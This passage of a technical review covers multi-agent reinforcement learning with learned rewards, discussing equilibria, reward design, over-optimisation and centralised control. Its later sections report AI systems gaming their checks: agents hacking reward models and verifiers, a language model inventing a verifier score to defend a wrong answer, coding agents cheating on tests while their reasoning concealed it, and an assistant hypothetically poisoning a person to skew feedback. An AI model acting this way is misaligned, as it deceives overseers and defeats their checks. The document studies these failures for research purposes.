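These results all assume that agents see the full state, but Harvest agents see only a window of it. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, prove convergence for agents that see only their own observations and don't communicate. The work required grows faster than any polynomial, though not exponentially with the number of agents. Their proof needs two conditions that Harvest violates. The first is that each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state, but Harvest agents eat from the same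 trees. The second is that old observations soon become irrelevant, but a patch that a Harvest agent saw stripped 500 steps ago is still bare.

For MARP, the theorems make it plausible that separate learners with a common payoff settle near an equilibrium, but they don't guarantee it for PPO agents with neural networks and partial observation. Even where the theorems apply, they don't establish which equilibrium the agents will reach.

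### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game from 1998 shows how much this can matter. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the corresponding cell:

| | Column agent: A | Column agent: B | Column agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

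The rewards are perfectly aligned and the best outcome is obvious from the table, but separate learners can't see the table. At first, each agent's partner acts more or less at random, so the row agent earns about −6.3 on average from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, and starts to favour C. The column agent also does best with C, which earns it 3.7 on average.

Once both agents play C, the row agent finds that B would earn 6 instead of 5 and switches. The column agent then switches to B as well, which raises the payoff to 7. An agent that then tries A alone gets −30, and one that tries C gets less than 7, so the agents stay at 7 although both would prefer 11.

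*QSIM* (2026), which uses the same game with its rows and columns rearranged, reports that many algorithms fail to settle on the best outcome or get stuck at safer ones. Raising the payoff from 7 to 11 requires both agents to switch at once. If the row agent expects its partner to play only A or B, A is its best choice only if it is at least 73% sure that the partner will play A; below that, C is better than A.

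Harvest could have a similar trap, even under a common payoff. If four agents eat every apple they reach, the fifth barely changes the group's total by holding back. It then has no reason to hold back, although the group would do far better if all five did.

The starting point can therefore affect which outcome learners converge to. The 2017 agents kept the orchard healthy while they were still moving partly at random, so learners in Harvest begin in a fairly good state. This may have helped the common payoff work so well in SocialJax, though the SocialJax results don't show how close the agents came to the best possible return.

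### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's score divided by the best achievable score. In the climbing game it is 7/11, or about 0.64, counting only equilibria in which the agents don't randomise. If the payoffs of 7, 6 and 5 were divided by 100, the game would keep the same two equilibria, but the ratio would fall to about 0.0064. An aligned reward therefore gives no useful guarantee, for games in general, of how close an equilibrium's score will be to the best achievable one.

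Some kinds of problem, however, do have a guarantee, and the choice of rewards affects it. In a covering problem, each agent chooses which sites to cover from a list of options, and the group's score is the total value of the sites that at least one agent covers. Suppose camera 1 can watch site A (worth 10) or B (worth 9), and camera 2 can watch A or C (worth 1).

| | Camera 2 watches A | Camera 2 watches C |
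|---|---|---|
| **Camera 1 watches A** | 10 | 11 |
| **Camera 1 watches B** | 19 | 10 |

With a common payoff, the cameras can get stuck at a score of 11, because if either switches alone, the score falls to 10. Suppose instead that each camera receives the full value of a site it watches alone and half the value of a site it shares. Camera 2 will leave C, worth 1, for a half share of A, worth 5. Camera 1 then does better by moving to B, worth 9, which raises the group's score to 19.

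Camera 2's first move raised its own reward but lowered the group's score from 11 to 10, so its reward is not aligned with the group's objective. This misalignment gets the group out of the bad equilibrium. In the first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) show more generally that rewards that differ from the group's objective can substantially improve the worst-case guarantee.

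Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, calculate this guarantee exactly for covering problems. Let $f(j)$ be the fraction of a site's value that each agent there receives when $j$ agents cover it, with $f(1) = 1$. For up to $n$ agents, the price of anarchy is $1/W$, where

$$W = 1 + \max_{1 \le j \le n-1}\big\{(j+1)f(j+1) - 1,\;\; j f(j) - f(j+1),\;\; j f(j+1)\big\}$$

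The difference reward, with covering nothing as the default, pays an agent only for sites that nobody else covers. At $j = 1$ the middle term is then $1 - 0 = 1$, so $W = 2$ and the guarantee is 0.5. Equal sharing sets $f(j) = 1/j$, which makes the last term $j/(j+1)$. In large groups this approaches 1, so the guarantee again approaches 0.5. The optimal payments lie between the two for pairs of agents and keep all the terms at or below about 0.58:

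| Reward | Alone at a site | Two agents | Three agents | Guarantee in large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal sharing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Optimal payments | 1 | 0.42 | 0.25 | $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$ |

The common payoff has the same guarantee as the difference reward, 0.5. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019) explain in a footnote to *When Smoothness is Not Enough* that an agent gains from a switch under one reward exactly when it gains under the other. The two rewards therefore have the same equilibria, including the worst one. The difference reward can't remove a bad equilibrium, but it can get agents to an equilibrium much faster, as in the bar experiment.

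In the same paper, Chandan and colleagues compared the common payoff with optimal rewards on 100,000 randomly generated scoring functions. The functions had diminishing returns, meaning that each extra agent at a site adds no more than the one before. Optimal rewards improved the guarantee by a factor of about 1.144 on average.

The improvement isn't confined to contrived cases. Paccagnan and Marden simulated 100,000 small problems in which ten vehicles each choose one target and destroy it with a probability of 80%. For each problem they found the worst equilibrium by checking every combination of choices:

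| Reward | Guaranteed share of the best score | Lowest share in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal sharing | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimal payments | 0.688 | 0.802 |

Optimal payments improve the worst case, but they can stop the best outcome from being an equilibrium. With a common payoff, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, since no agent can improve on it. If camera 1 could only watch A and site C were worth 4, the best score would be 14, with camera 2 at C. Under optimal payments, camera 2 would leave C for half of A, worth 5, and the score would fall to 10. Under a common payoff, it would stay at C. A designer who expects the agents to find a good equilibrium anyway may therefore prefer the common payoff.

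*Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) proves that, for a wider class of problems with diminishing returns, well-chosen rewards guarantee that every equilibrium achieves at least $1 - c/e$ of the optimal value. The curvature $c$ measures how much less the last agent at a site adds than the first. If every agent adds equally, $c$ is 0 and every equilibrium is optimal. If the last agent adds half as much as the first, $c$ is 0.5 and the guarantee is about 0.82. The $1 - c/e$ guarantee matches the best available from fast centralised algorithms for submodular problems, a broader class that also has diminishing returns. The worst-case loss from decentralisation can therefore be small when the rewards are well chosen.

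These designs require the designer to know how each site's value depends on the number of agents there, and they cover only a single round of choices. In Harvest, the value of visiting a patch depends on what everyone does for hundreds of steps. MARP's reward model would have to learn payments that improve the equilibria, but its labels only compare the outcomes of whole episodes.

### Moving targets, exploration and similar policies

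Agents can also fail to reach any equilibrium if they react too strongly to one another. Suppose two agents harvest the same patch while an equally good patch is empty. Each would gain by moving if the other stayed. If both move at once, they share the new patch and have the same reason to move back.

Taking turns avoids this. In another of Paccagnan and Marden's simulations, 100 network nodes took turns choosing which files to store, and settled within 11 rounds in every run they examined. Smaller steps help when agents update together. For one-step potential games with rewards between 0 and 1, Sun and colleagues prove that the potential rises at every update if the learning rate is below $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ agents, which is 0.45 for five agents and 0.1 for 100. PPO's limit on policy changes may steady learning in a similar way, but the proof doesn't cover it.

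In MARP, the reward model also keeps learning from the episodes that the agents produce, so the potential that the agents are increasing changes during training. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* studies a related situation, in which the game changes in response to the agents' policies. In its experiments, these changes significantly affected convergence, and natural policy gradient methods were more robust to them than other gradient methods.

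Exploration is also harder in groups. Suppose both agents in the climbing game have settled on B but pick a random action 10% of the time. Each then plays A once in 30 rounds, and both play it together only once in 900. An agent that tries A usually meets a partner playing B, so its average reward for A is about −27.6. Exploring more therefore gives it more evidence against the best action. Five agents exploring at the same rate would all try a given action together only once in 24 million rounds.

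Caftory and colleagues expect agents that share a reward model to learn similar policies. Whether this helps depends on the task. In the climbing game, two agents that always made the same choice would only ever score 11, 7 or 5, and could easily learn to choose A. But similar policies don't ensure matching choices, because two agents that randomise separately will still often choose differently. Similarity hurts when agents need to split up. If two agents with the same policy and the same observation choose between two patches worth 1 each, the best they can do is randomise evenly, which scores 1.5 on average. Agents with different policies could cover both patches and score 2.

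Agents may also come to depend on the partners they trained with. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), two chasers trained with independent PPO shared a reward for catching a runner. They did well together but showed signs of free-riding, where one agent leaves the work to the other. A shared reward permits this because both agents receive it whoever makes the catch. The chasers' performance dropped sharply with unfamiliar partners. MARP's tests don't cover unfamiliar partners, because its agents always play with the group they learned in.

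### Ways out of a poor equilibrium

One remedy is to make the agents optimistic. An optimistic agent lowers its estimate of an action only a little after a bad result, since its partner may have been exploring, and raises it more after a good one. In the extreme case, an agent remembers only the best reward each action has ever earned. In the climbing game, both agents would then choose A as soon as they had played it together once.

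*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that optimistic updates steered agents away from poor equilibria in a gridworld. Its results are less convincing for a task in which agents balance a ball together, where the best optimistic version scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for an older optimistic method and 167.1 for plain independent learners. The plain learners' standard deviation was 4.1, so the clearer benefit was more consistent results.

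Optimism has a drawback when rewards depend on luck. An agent that remembers only the best result of each action would prefer an action that yields 12 once in 100 tries, and otherwise nothing, to one that always yields 11. It would also favour any action that a learned reward model had once overestimated.

Other researchers have made agents more cautious instead. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) replaces the Nash equilibrium with one in which agents are risk-averse and more likely to choose better actions, but sometimes choose worse ones. This equilibrium is unique, so agents can't aim for different ones at different stages of a task. In Overcooked, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners, which used Nash equilibria. Agents that sometimes chose worse actions but weren't risk-averse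 had no such advantage. In the tag game, risk-averse chasers scored slightly lower with familiar partners, but their scores barely fell with new ones.

A unique equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the climbing game, risk aversion makes A even less attractive because of the possible −30 payoff. Risk aversion suits agents whose partners may be unreliable, but optimism is better for groups that need to discover a risky joint plan.

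Communication addresses the problem more directly. If one agent can announce that it will play A, the other can safely do the same, and a common payoff gives neither a reason to lie. With many agents and partial observation, sharing information takes a lot of work. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that an earlier convergence result based on information sharing requires work that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

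Agents can also explore together without exchanging messages while they act, by following an agreed schedule. In the climbing game, they can try all nine combinations of actions in nine rounds. Five Harvest agents have far too many joint actions to try them all, so their schedule would have to consist of a few whole policies. For example, all five could leave lone apples uneaten for an entire episode, then compare the group's score with that of an ordinary episode. But someone would first have to think of that policy, and MARP was meant to make such guesses unnecessary.

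The simplest option for a designer is to train several groups from different starting policies and keep the one that scores best on the collective measure. In the climbing game, if agents start from a random pair of actions and take turns switching to their best response, a third of the starts lead to 11. With five independent starts, the chance that at least one leads to 11 is 87%. The starting policies have to differ enough to lead to different equilibria. If every group begins by acting evenly at random, as in the example above, all five may end up at 7.

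## What happens when the learned reward is wrong

Keeping the group with the best score helps only if the score reflects what the designer wants. A learned reward can fail because the collective measure doesn't match the collective objective, or because the reward model doesn't match the measure. More labels and a better network can fix only the second problem. If the measure is wrong, a more accurate reward model makes the agents better at pursuing the wrong objective.

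### High scores for bad outcomes

Suppose five agents wander around Harvest for 999 steps without eating or shooting, and then each takes one apple at step 1,000. They all have one apple, so equality is 1. The average harvest time is step 1,000, so sustainability is as high as it can be. No agent was in time-out, so peace is 1. No episode could score higher on any of these three measures or on their product. But the group collected only five apples, so efficiency is 0.005.

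If the agents ate nothing, equality would be 0/0 and sustainability would be the average of an empty list, so the programmer would have to decide how to score such an episode.

MARP's agents act on what they currently see and have no clock, so they probably couldn't time the last step this precisely. But they don't need timing to score well on peace, because agents that never fire get a perfect peace score even while they strip the orchard.

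Caftory and colleagues multiply by efficiency, which removes the worst cases. We can compare the waiting agents with two other groups, one that collects 500 apples at a steady rate and one that eats nothing for 500 steps and then collects 400 apples at a steady rate. In all three groups the agents share equally and never shoot.

| | Wait for the last step | Steady harvest | Late harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
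| Efficiency | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sustainability | 1,000 | 500 | 750 |
| Efficiency × equality | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Efficiency × sustainability | 5 | 250 | 300 |

The waiting group now comes last on both products. But efficiency times sustainability ranks the late harvest first, although it produced 100 fewer apples. Efficiency times peace can reward violence that raises the yield. Keeping one of five agents in time-out for the whole episode lowers peace to 0.8, so the product rises if this increases the yield by more than 25%. None of the four measures covers the state of the orchard at the end, so the agents can strip every tree in the last few steps without losing any points.

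These are cases of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that when a measure leaves out something important, optimisation can sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the measure. Its standard example is an agent in the racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. The damage is smaller when the things a designer cares about are hard to separate. In Harvest, agents must keep the orchard alive to get a high yield over a long episode. Equality is easier to lose, as happened in the Local-Trajectory runs trained on efficiency alone.

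Caftory and colleagues noticed this loss because they tracked all four measures while training on one. Auditing agents against measures not used in training is the main protection against a bad measure. In Harvest, a designer could also run the trained agents for another 1,000 steps, which would expose a group that strips the orchard just before the usual end. An audit becomes less informative if the designer keeps adjusting the training until the agents pass, because the training is then aimed at the audit too.

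### Over-optimisation

Even if the measure is perfect, the reward model is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. Agents trained on it learn whatever behaviour it scores highly, including behaviour it scores too highly. The predicted reward can then keep rising while the true quality of the behaviour levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour responses containing apologies. The language model being trained on it learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed.

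Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in single language models. Human labels are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. Its preferences trained smaller reward models, and the researchers optimised a language model against these while tracking the gold score. One of their methods was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence $K$, which expresses how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. For best-of-$n$,

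$$K = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.16, the score peaks at 1.0 when $n$ is about 1,400 and falls to 0.93 when $n$ is 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

Some of the shortfall is ordinary selection bias. If the predicted reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any predicted gain is real. The true score would still rise in that case, so a fall must have another cause, such as much larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour.

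Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and above that number more data helped. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the original. The penalty worked like stopping training early, in that it limited the damage but did not raise the best achievable gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

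$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the data part of this formula, $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain when labels were noise-free. The fit was slightly worse when noise had flipped a third of the labels. The formula implies that the best gain grows very slowly with more comparisons, since going from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

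The experiments selected among responses from a fixed language model and didn't train a new policy, so the exact numbers may not apply to agents in a game. The proof still matters for MARP, because it shows that the number of different responses in the comparisons limits the gain. MARP's buffer allows millions of pairs, all from a few thousand episodes, so the number of pairs greatly overstates how much the model can learn from them.

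### Retraining on fresh episodes

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes over-optimisation to distribution shift. As a policy improves, its behaviour stops resembling the behaviour in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the reward model becomes inaccurate. The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

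In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a gold model as the judge. In each round they compared responses from the latest policy, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. After a single round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. With repeated rounds, the score stayed positive at similar distances when each round restarted from the original policy. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

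The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting from the original policy every time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised.

MARP also pools old and new episodes, but its agents never restart. Restarting may matter less here than it did for Wolf and colleagues, because MARP retrains its reward model after about two policy updates, while their policies trained for 6,000 steps against a fixed reward. MARP's agents therefore have little time to exploit any one error. A plot of predicted reward against the measure during training would show whether the two ever diverged, but Caftory and colleagues don't include one.

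With human judges, frequent retraining would be expensive. Ackermann and colleagues avoid the need for new labels by reweighting the existing comparisons so that those resembling the current policy's behaviour count for more. This can't help with behaviour absent from the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers through the screen, covers a system whose reward model trains on the current agent's own behaviour, but still describes robustness under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

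### When every agent relies on the same model

Five agents that use one reward model also share its mistakes. Suppose each agent receives the sum of all five predictions, and each prediction has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the sum has a standard deviation of about 2.2. If all five agents behave alike and the model makes the same error for each, the standard deviation is 5.

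A small mistake in the learned reward can also do harm only when every agent acts on it. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this problem group over-optimisation. In his model, improving a metric helps up to a threshold and does harm beyond it, and the agents can cross that threshold together even though none can cross it alone. Suppose a patch in Harvest can replace 10 extra apples every 100 steps, and an error in the reward model makes each agent take 3 too many in that time. The patch can recover from one agent's error, but it shrinks when five agents take 15 extra apples. A designer who tested the learned reward on one agent at a time would find nothing wrong.

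The group can also move away from the training data faster than any of its members. When agents choose their actions separately, their KL divergences add up, so if each of five policies has a divergence of 2, the joint policy has a divergence of 10. A limit that keeps one agent close to the training data may therefore be too loose for the group. MARP has no such limit, since PPO restricts only how much the policy changes in each update.

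MARP's reward model can be wrong even when nothing in an agent's view is new. Eating an apple from a full patch may be harmless while the other agents hold back, but harmful when four of them are about to arrive from outside the agent's view. The observation and action are the same in both cases, so the model predicts the same reward. Retraining can adjust that reward to the group's current behaviour, but the new reward will be out of date when the behaviour changes again.

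Training several reward models and combining their predictions can reduce shared errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with single language models. Suppose three models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for eating a lone apple. Their average is 0.4, so the outlier still has a large influence. A pessimistic designer would use the minimum, 0.1, which an agent can raise only by finding behaviour that all three models score above 0.1. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did little better than using the newest one alone. Both averaging and taking the minimum improved considerably with larger reward models. *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from ensembles as partial.

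Neither method helps if all the models learned from the same bad measure, because they will all be wrong in the same way. Pessimism also lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar behaviour, including a good joint plan the group has never tried. In the climbing game, it would discourage the agents from choosing A, much as risk aversion does. Giving each agent its own reward model would make shared errors less likely, but the agents' payoffs would no longer be identical, so the convergence results for potential games would hold only approximately.

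### Evidence from teams of language models

There is little direct evidence about over-optimisation in groups. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing it in *MAPoRL*. They trained teams of language models to answer maths and language questions over several turns of discussion. The reward for each answer was a learned verifier's estimate of the probability that it was correct. The verifier was correct about 91% of the time on maths and 92% on language inference.

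The models still exploited weaknesses in the verifier. They gave very short answers with no reasoning, and when the researchers penalised these, some models padded their answers with meaningless text. Others repeated words or added stray punctuation after the final answer. Park and colleagues added a penalty or check for each problem and report that such cases became much rarer. However, they don't give counts of the failures, so it isn't clear whether a team exploits a verifier more than a single agent would.

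In one version of the reward, an agent's score for its current answer also includes the average score of all the agents' later answers. This encourages agents to help each other, but an agent can also gain by leading the others to an answer that the verifier overrates. This is easier because the agents see one another's answers and scores. In one example, a model that had not gone through this training gave a wrong answer, invented a verifier score of 0.932 for it, and cited the score as evidence that the answer was right.

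Agents can also pick up exploits from each other without training together. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with a flawed automatic test, which the agents learned to pass without solving the task. They then gave other models five of these agents' passing programs, written for different tasks, as references. With examples from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its own programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%, Claude Opus 5 in 16% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. On hard tasks, the cheating sometimes continued through a chain of models after the original agent had left.

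The flawed test was a fixed program rather than a learned reward, and the researchers had given the original agents information about the testing environment before training. Without this step, the cheating hardly spread. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often exploits would arise and spread in a system like MARP.

The study by Hu and colleagues shows the value of an independent audit. They kept a stricter test out of training and counted a program as cheating only if it contained a known exploit, passed the flawed test and failed the strict one. Reading the agents' reasoning was much less reliable. For two of the four trained models, the reasoning concealed or disguised nearly every exploit. Code review let fewer cheating programs through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

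### Influencing the people who give feedback

When rewards come from people, an agent may benefit from changing what another agent learns. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, a forum post, illustrates this with a vaccine game. Two people want two types of vaccine in different proportions, and each has an AI assistant that doesn't know their preferences. Each person says which type they prefer, and the assistants then produce vaccines. But one assistant can poison the other person, who then gives no feedback.

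Suppose each assistant makes 100 doses, and the poisoner's user wants only type 1 while the other person wants only type 2. With honest feedback, the two assistants produce 100 doses of each type. If the other assistant gets no feedback and splits its production evenly, they produce 150 doses of type 1 and 50 of type 2. The poisoner has shifted production towards its user's preference without tampering with the other assistant.

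The post proposes a shared value prior, under which each assistant starts by assuming that people want similar things. The other person's answer then contains information about what the assistant's own user wants, and the assistant loses that information if it silences them. But this loss matters less as the assistant learns more about its user, as the author acknowledges and a commenter stresses. Another commenter points out that with many people, an assistant could learn enough from some of them and still manipulate the rest. The assumption may also be false, and it could encourage an assistant to interrogate people for information.

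The possibility of manipulation can make feedback useless, even if no manipulation takes place. The post proves this for a manipulator that can make a person behave in any way it likes and doesn't care which people behave in which way. If an observer can't rule out this kind of manipulation, they can learn nothing about a person's preferences from that person's behaviour.

MARP currently avoids the problem because its judge is a formula. If a person did the judging instead, having one judge for the whole group would at least leave no rival judge to silence. MAGPIE would be more vulnerable if people replaced its rules, because it has separate judges. The incentive is still weaker than in the vaccine game, where the feedback and its consequences are part of the same game. In MARP and MAGPIE, the labels come afterwards, and the agents aren't trained to plan for their effect on future reward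 models.

But agents can learn to mislead a judge without such planning, because behaviour that merely looks good gets better labels. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a language model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate.

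## One controller for all actions, and the forms in between

A designer could avoid the problems of separate learning by having one policy choose for everyone. A central controller maps all the agents' observations to one joint action:

$$\pi(a^1, \dots, a^N \mid o^1, \dots, o^N)$$

For a controller, the climbing game is a choice among nine options. It can try each once and keep the one with the reward of 11, while separate learners tend to get stuck at 7. It also has to divide the score only over time steps, not among agents. Harvest stops being a social dilemma, because nobody else can eat the apples that the controller leaves. The controller would be in much the same position as the lone agent that learned to harvest sustainably in 2017, but with five bodies.

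But central control does not correct a wrong reward. It may make some errors worse, because a controller can carry out plans that require all the agents to act together. For example, efficiency times sustainability ranks a late harvest above a steady one that yields more apples. A controller trained on this product could hold all five agents back until step 500. If the agents learned separately with own-share rewards, one would probably start eating before then.

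### The number of joint actions

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With eight actions each, five Harvest agents have 32,768 joint actions, and twenty would have $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$. A controller that checked a billion per second would need more than 36 years to go through all the joint actions for twenty agents, and it has to make a new decision at every step. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this growth as the reason treating a team as one large agent doesn't scale.

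A controller can avoid listing every joint action by having its network output eight probabilities for each agent, which is only 160 numbers for twenty agents. But if it then draws each agent's action separately, it explores much as separate learners do, and in the climbing game it can drift towards the same poor outcomes. Choosing the row agent's action first, and taking it into account when choosing the column agent's, avoids this. Once the controller has learned that A is the column agent's best response to A, it can learn that A is the row agent's best choice. This still requires only 160 probabilities per step for twenty agents, but the controller must choose the actions in sequence and needs every agent's observations.

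### What local observation costs

If the agents can't send their observations to a controller in time, they have to act on what they see themselves. Suppose that two agents each watch one patch. Each patch is full or thin with equal probability, independently of the other. Thin patches need rest, and there is room to store only one harvest. The group scores 1 if the right agents harvest and 0 otherwise:

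| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Who should harvest |
|---|---|---|
| full | full | exactly one agent, no matter which |
| full | thin | agent 1 |
| thin | full | agent 2 |
| thin | thin | nobody |

A controller that sees both patches scores 1 in every row. To get the last three rows right, an agent that sees only its own patch must harvest when the patch is full and rest when it is thin. But then both agents harvest in the first row, which is wrong there. Every pair of local policies fails in at least one row, so the best possible average is 0.75. Acting at random doesn't help, because a random policy is a mixture of fixed ones.

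No reward model can remove this loss, because it would remain even if the agents had a perfect common payoff and someone worked out their policies in advance. The agents can remove it with one bit of communication. If agent 1 announces whether its patch is full, agent 2 can harvest only when its own patch is full and agent 1's is thin.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first version 2000) gave the general problem its standard form. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the next state and a shared reward depend on all the agents' actions. Each agent receives its own observations, and its local policy maps the history of these observations to an action. The question is whether any set of local policies earns an expected total reward of at least $K$ within $T$ steps.

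The difficulty of answering it depends on who knows what:

| Who decides, and on what information | Complexity | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A controller that sees the full state | P-complete | polynomial |
| A controller that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | exponential with known exact methods |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | probably doubly exponential |

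Exponential time grows like $2^n$ and doubly exponential time like $2^{2^n}$. At $n = 5$, the first is 32 and the second is about 4.3 billion. Bernstein and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the decentralised problem. With three or more agents, this is true even if their observations together reveal the full state. In that case, pooling the observations in one controller would turn the hardest problem in the table into the easiest.

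The proof is a larger version of the two-patch example. Each of the two agents learns one position on a grid and must name a tile for it. The reward is 0 if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling of the grid and −1 otherwise. A controller that saw both positions would need only two tiles that fit together, but the agents need policies that work for every pair of positions, which amounts to tiling the whole grid. Revealing the positions takes $4 \log_2 n$ steps on an $n \times n$ grid, so a 40-step problem can contain a tiling puzzle with more than a million squares.

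These are worst-case results for finding the best policies, and they don't rule out learners finding good ones. They also apply to a fixed number of agents and a problem description that lists every joint action, so "polynomial" means polynomial in the length of a list that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Central training with local action

The usual compromise is central training with decentralised action, where agents share information only while they learn. One group of methods learns a value for the whole team and breaks it into parts. Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add up a value for each agent:

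$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i(o^i, a^i)$$

Each agent can then pick the action with its highest $Q_i$, and the resulting joint action has the highest estimated team value.

The sum works if each agent's contribution is independent of what the others do, which is not the case in the climbing game. If VDN sees all nine outcomes equally often, the best-fitting sum is −9.2 when both agents play A, although the true payoff is 11. When both play C, it is 8.8, although the true payoff is 5. That is the highest estimate in the table, so the agents choose C. The −30 payoffs lower the estimate for A, just as they do for separate learners.

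QMIX, which Mu and colleagues use in MAGPIE, replaces the sum with a learned function that can depend on the state. Because this function never falls when one agent's value rises, it can't represent cases where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. In the climbing game, the row agent should prefer A to C if its partner plays A (11 against 0), and C to A if its partner plays B (0 against −30), but QMIX ranks A and C in the same order in both cases. So even if MAGPIE's reward models learned all nine payoffs correctly, QMIX might still lead the agents to the wrong cell. Harvest has similar cases, because whether an agent should leave a lone apple depends on whether another agent is about to eat it.

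Central critics, which use information from the whole group to guide the agents' policies during training, avoid this restriction. COMA, which builds on the difference reward, compares an agent's action with the average over the actions it might have taken:

$$A^i = Q(s, a) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid s)\, Q(s, b, a^{-i})$$

MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, subtracts the average value of the state, $V(s)$, which is the same for every agent. Suppose that both agents in the climbing game still choose evenly at random and happen to play B (row) and C (column), for a payoff of 6:

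| | Credit for the row agent's B | Credit for the column agent's C |
|---|---|---|
| COMA | 6 − 3.7 = 2.3 | 6 − (−5.7) = 11.7 |
| MAPPO | 6 − (−3.4) = 9.4 | 6 − (−3.4) = 9.4 |

COMA gives the column agent more credit because its choice avoided a payoff of −30. MAPPO gives both agents the same credit, so each has to learn its own contribution over many rounds.

COMA's precision requires a critic that is hard to train, because the number of joint actions it must evaluate grows exponentially with the size of the team. This may help explain why COMA, despite using extra information during training, did worse than plain independent learners in the larger prey-tracking teams that Castellini and colleagues tested. They add that the usual remedy for the critic's shifting training targets, a slowly updated copy of the critic, needs careful tuning and may slow learning further as the team grows.

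COMA also examines one agent at a time, which can be a poor fit for joint work. Zhao and Xie use the example of three warehouse robots that have to carry a fridge together while a fourth does nothing. Their method, MACA, combines three comparisons, which average over one agent's actions, everyone's actions, and the actions of a subgroup that a network identifies as closely linked at that moment. Zhao and Xie report better results than earlier methods in StarCraft combat, especially in a version with more randomness. A more thorough approach, the Shapley value, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. There are 120 such orders for five agents and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for twenty.

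None of these methods would raise the 0.75 in the two-patch example, since central training doesn't let an agent see more when it acts. The methods also usually assume a single team objective. In *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity*, Li, Luo and colleagues study agents that weigh several goals differently, such as saving time and saving energy. They argue that central training isn't enough if the agents' weights are hidden, because the critic can't predict which policies those weights will lead to. They also present a theorem that the usual equilibrium for games with private information is then inapplicable, even if everyone knows how the weights are distributed. This is surprising, because economists designed that equilibrium for such games. Their practical argument about the critic is more convincing. They give the critic every agent's weights during training, and report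 better results than existing methods on two sets of test problems.

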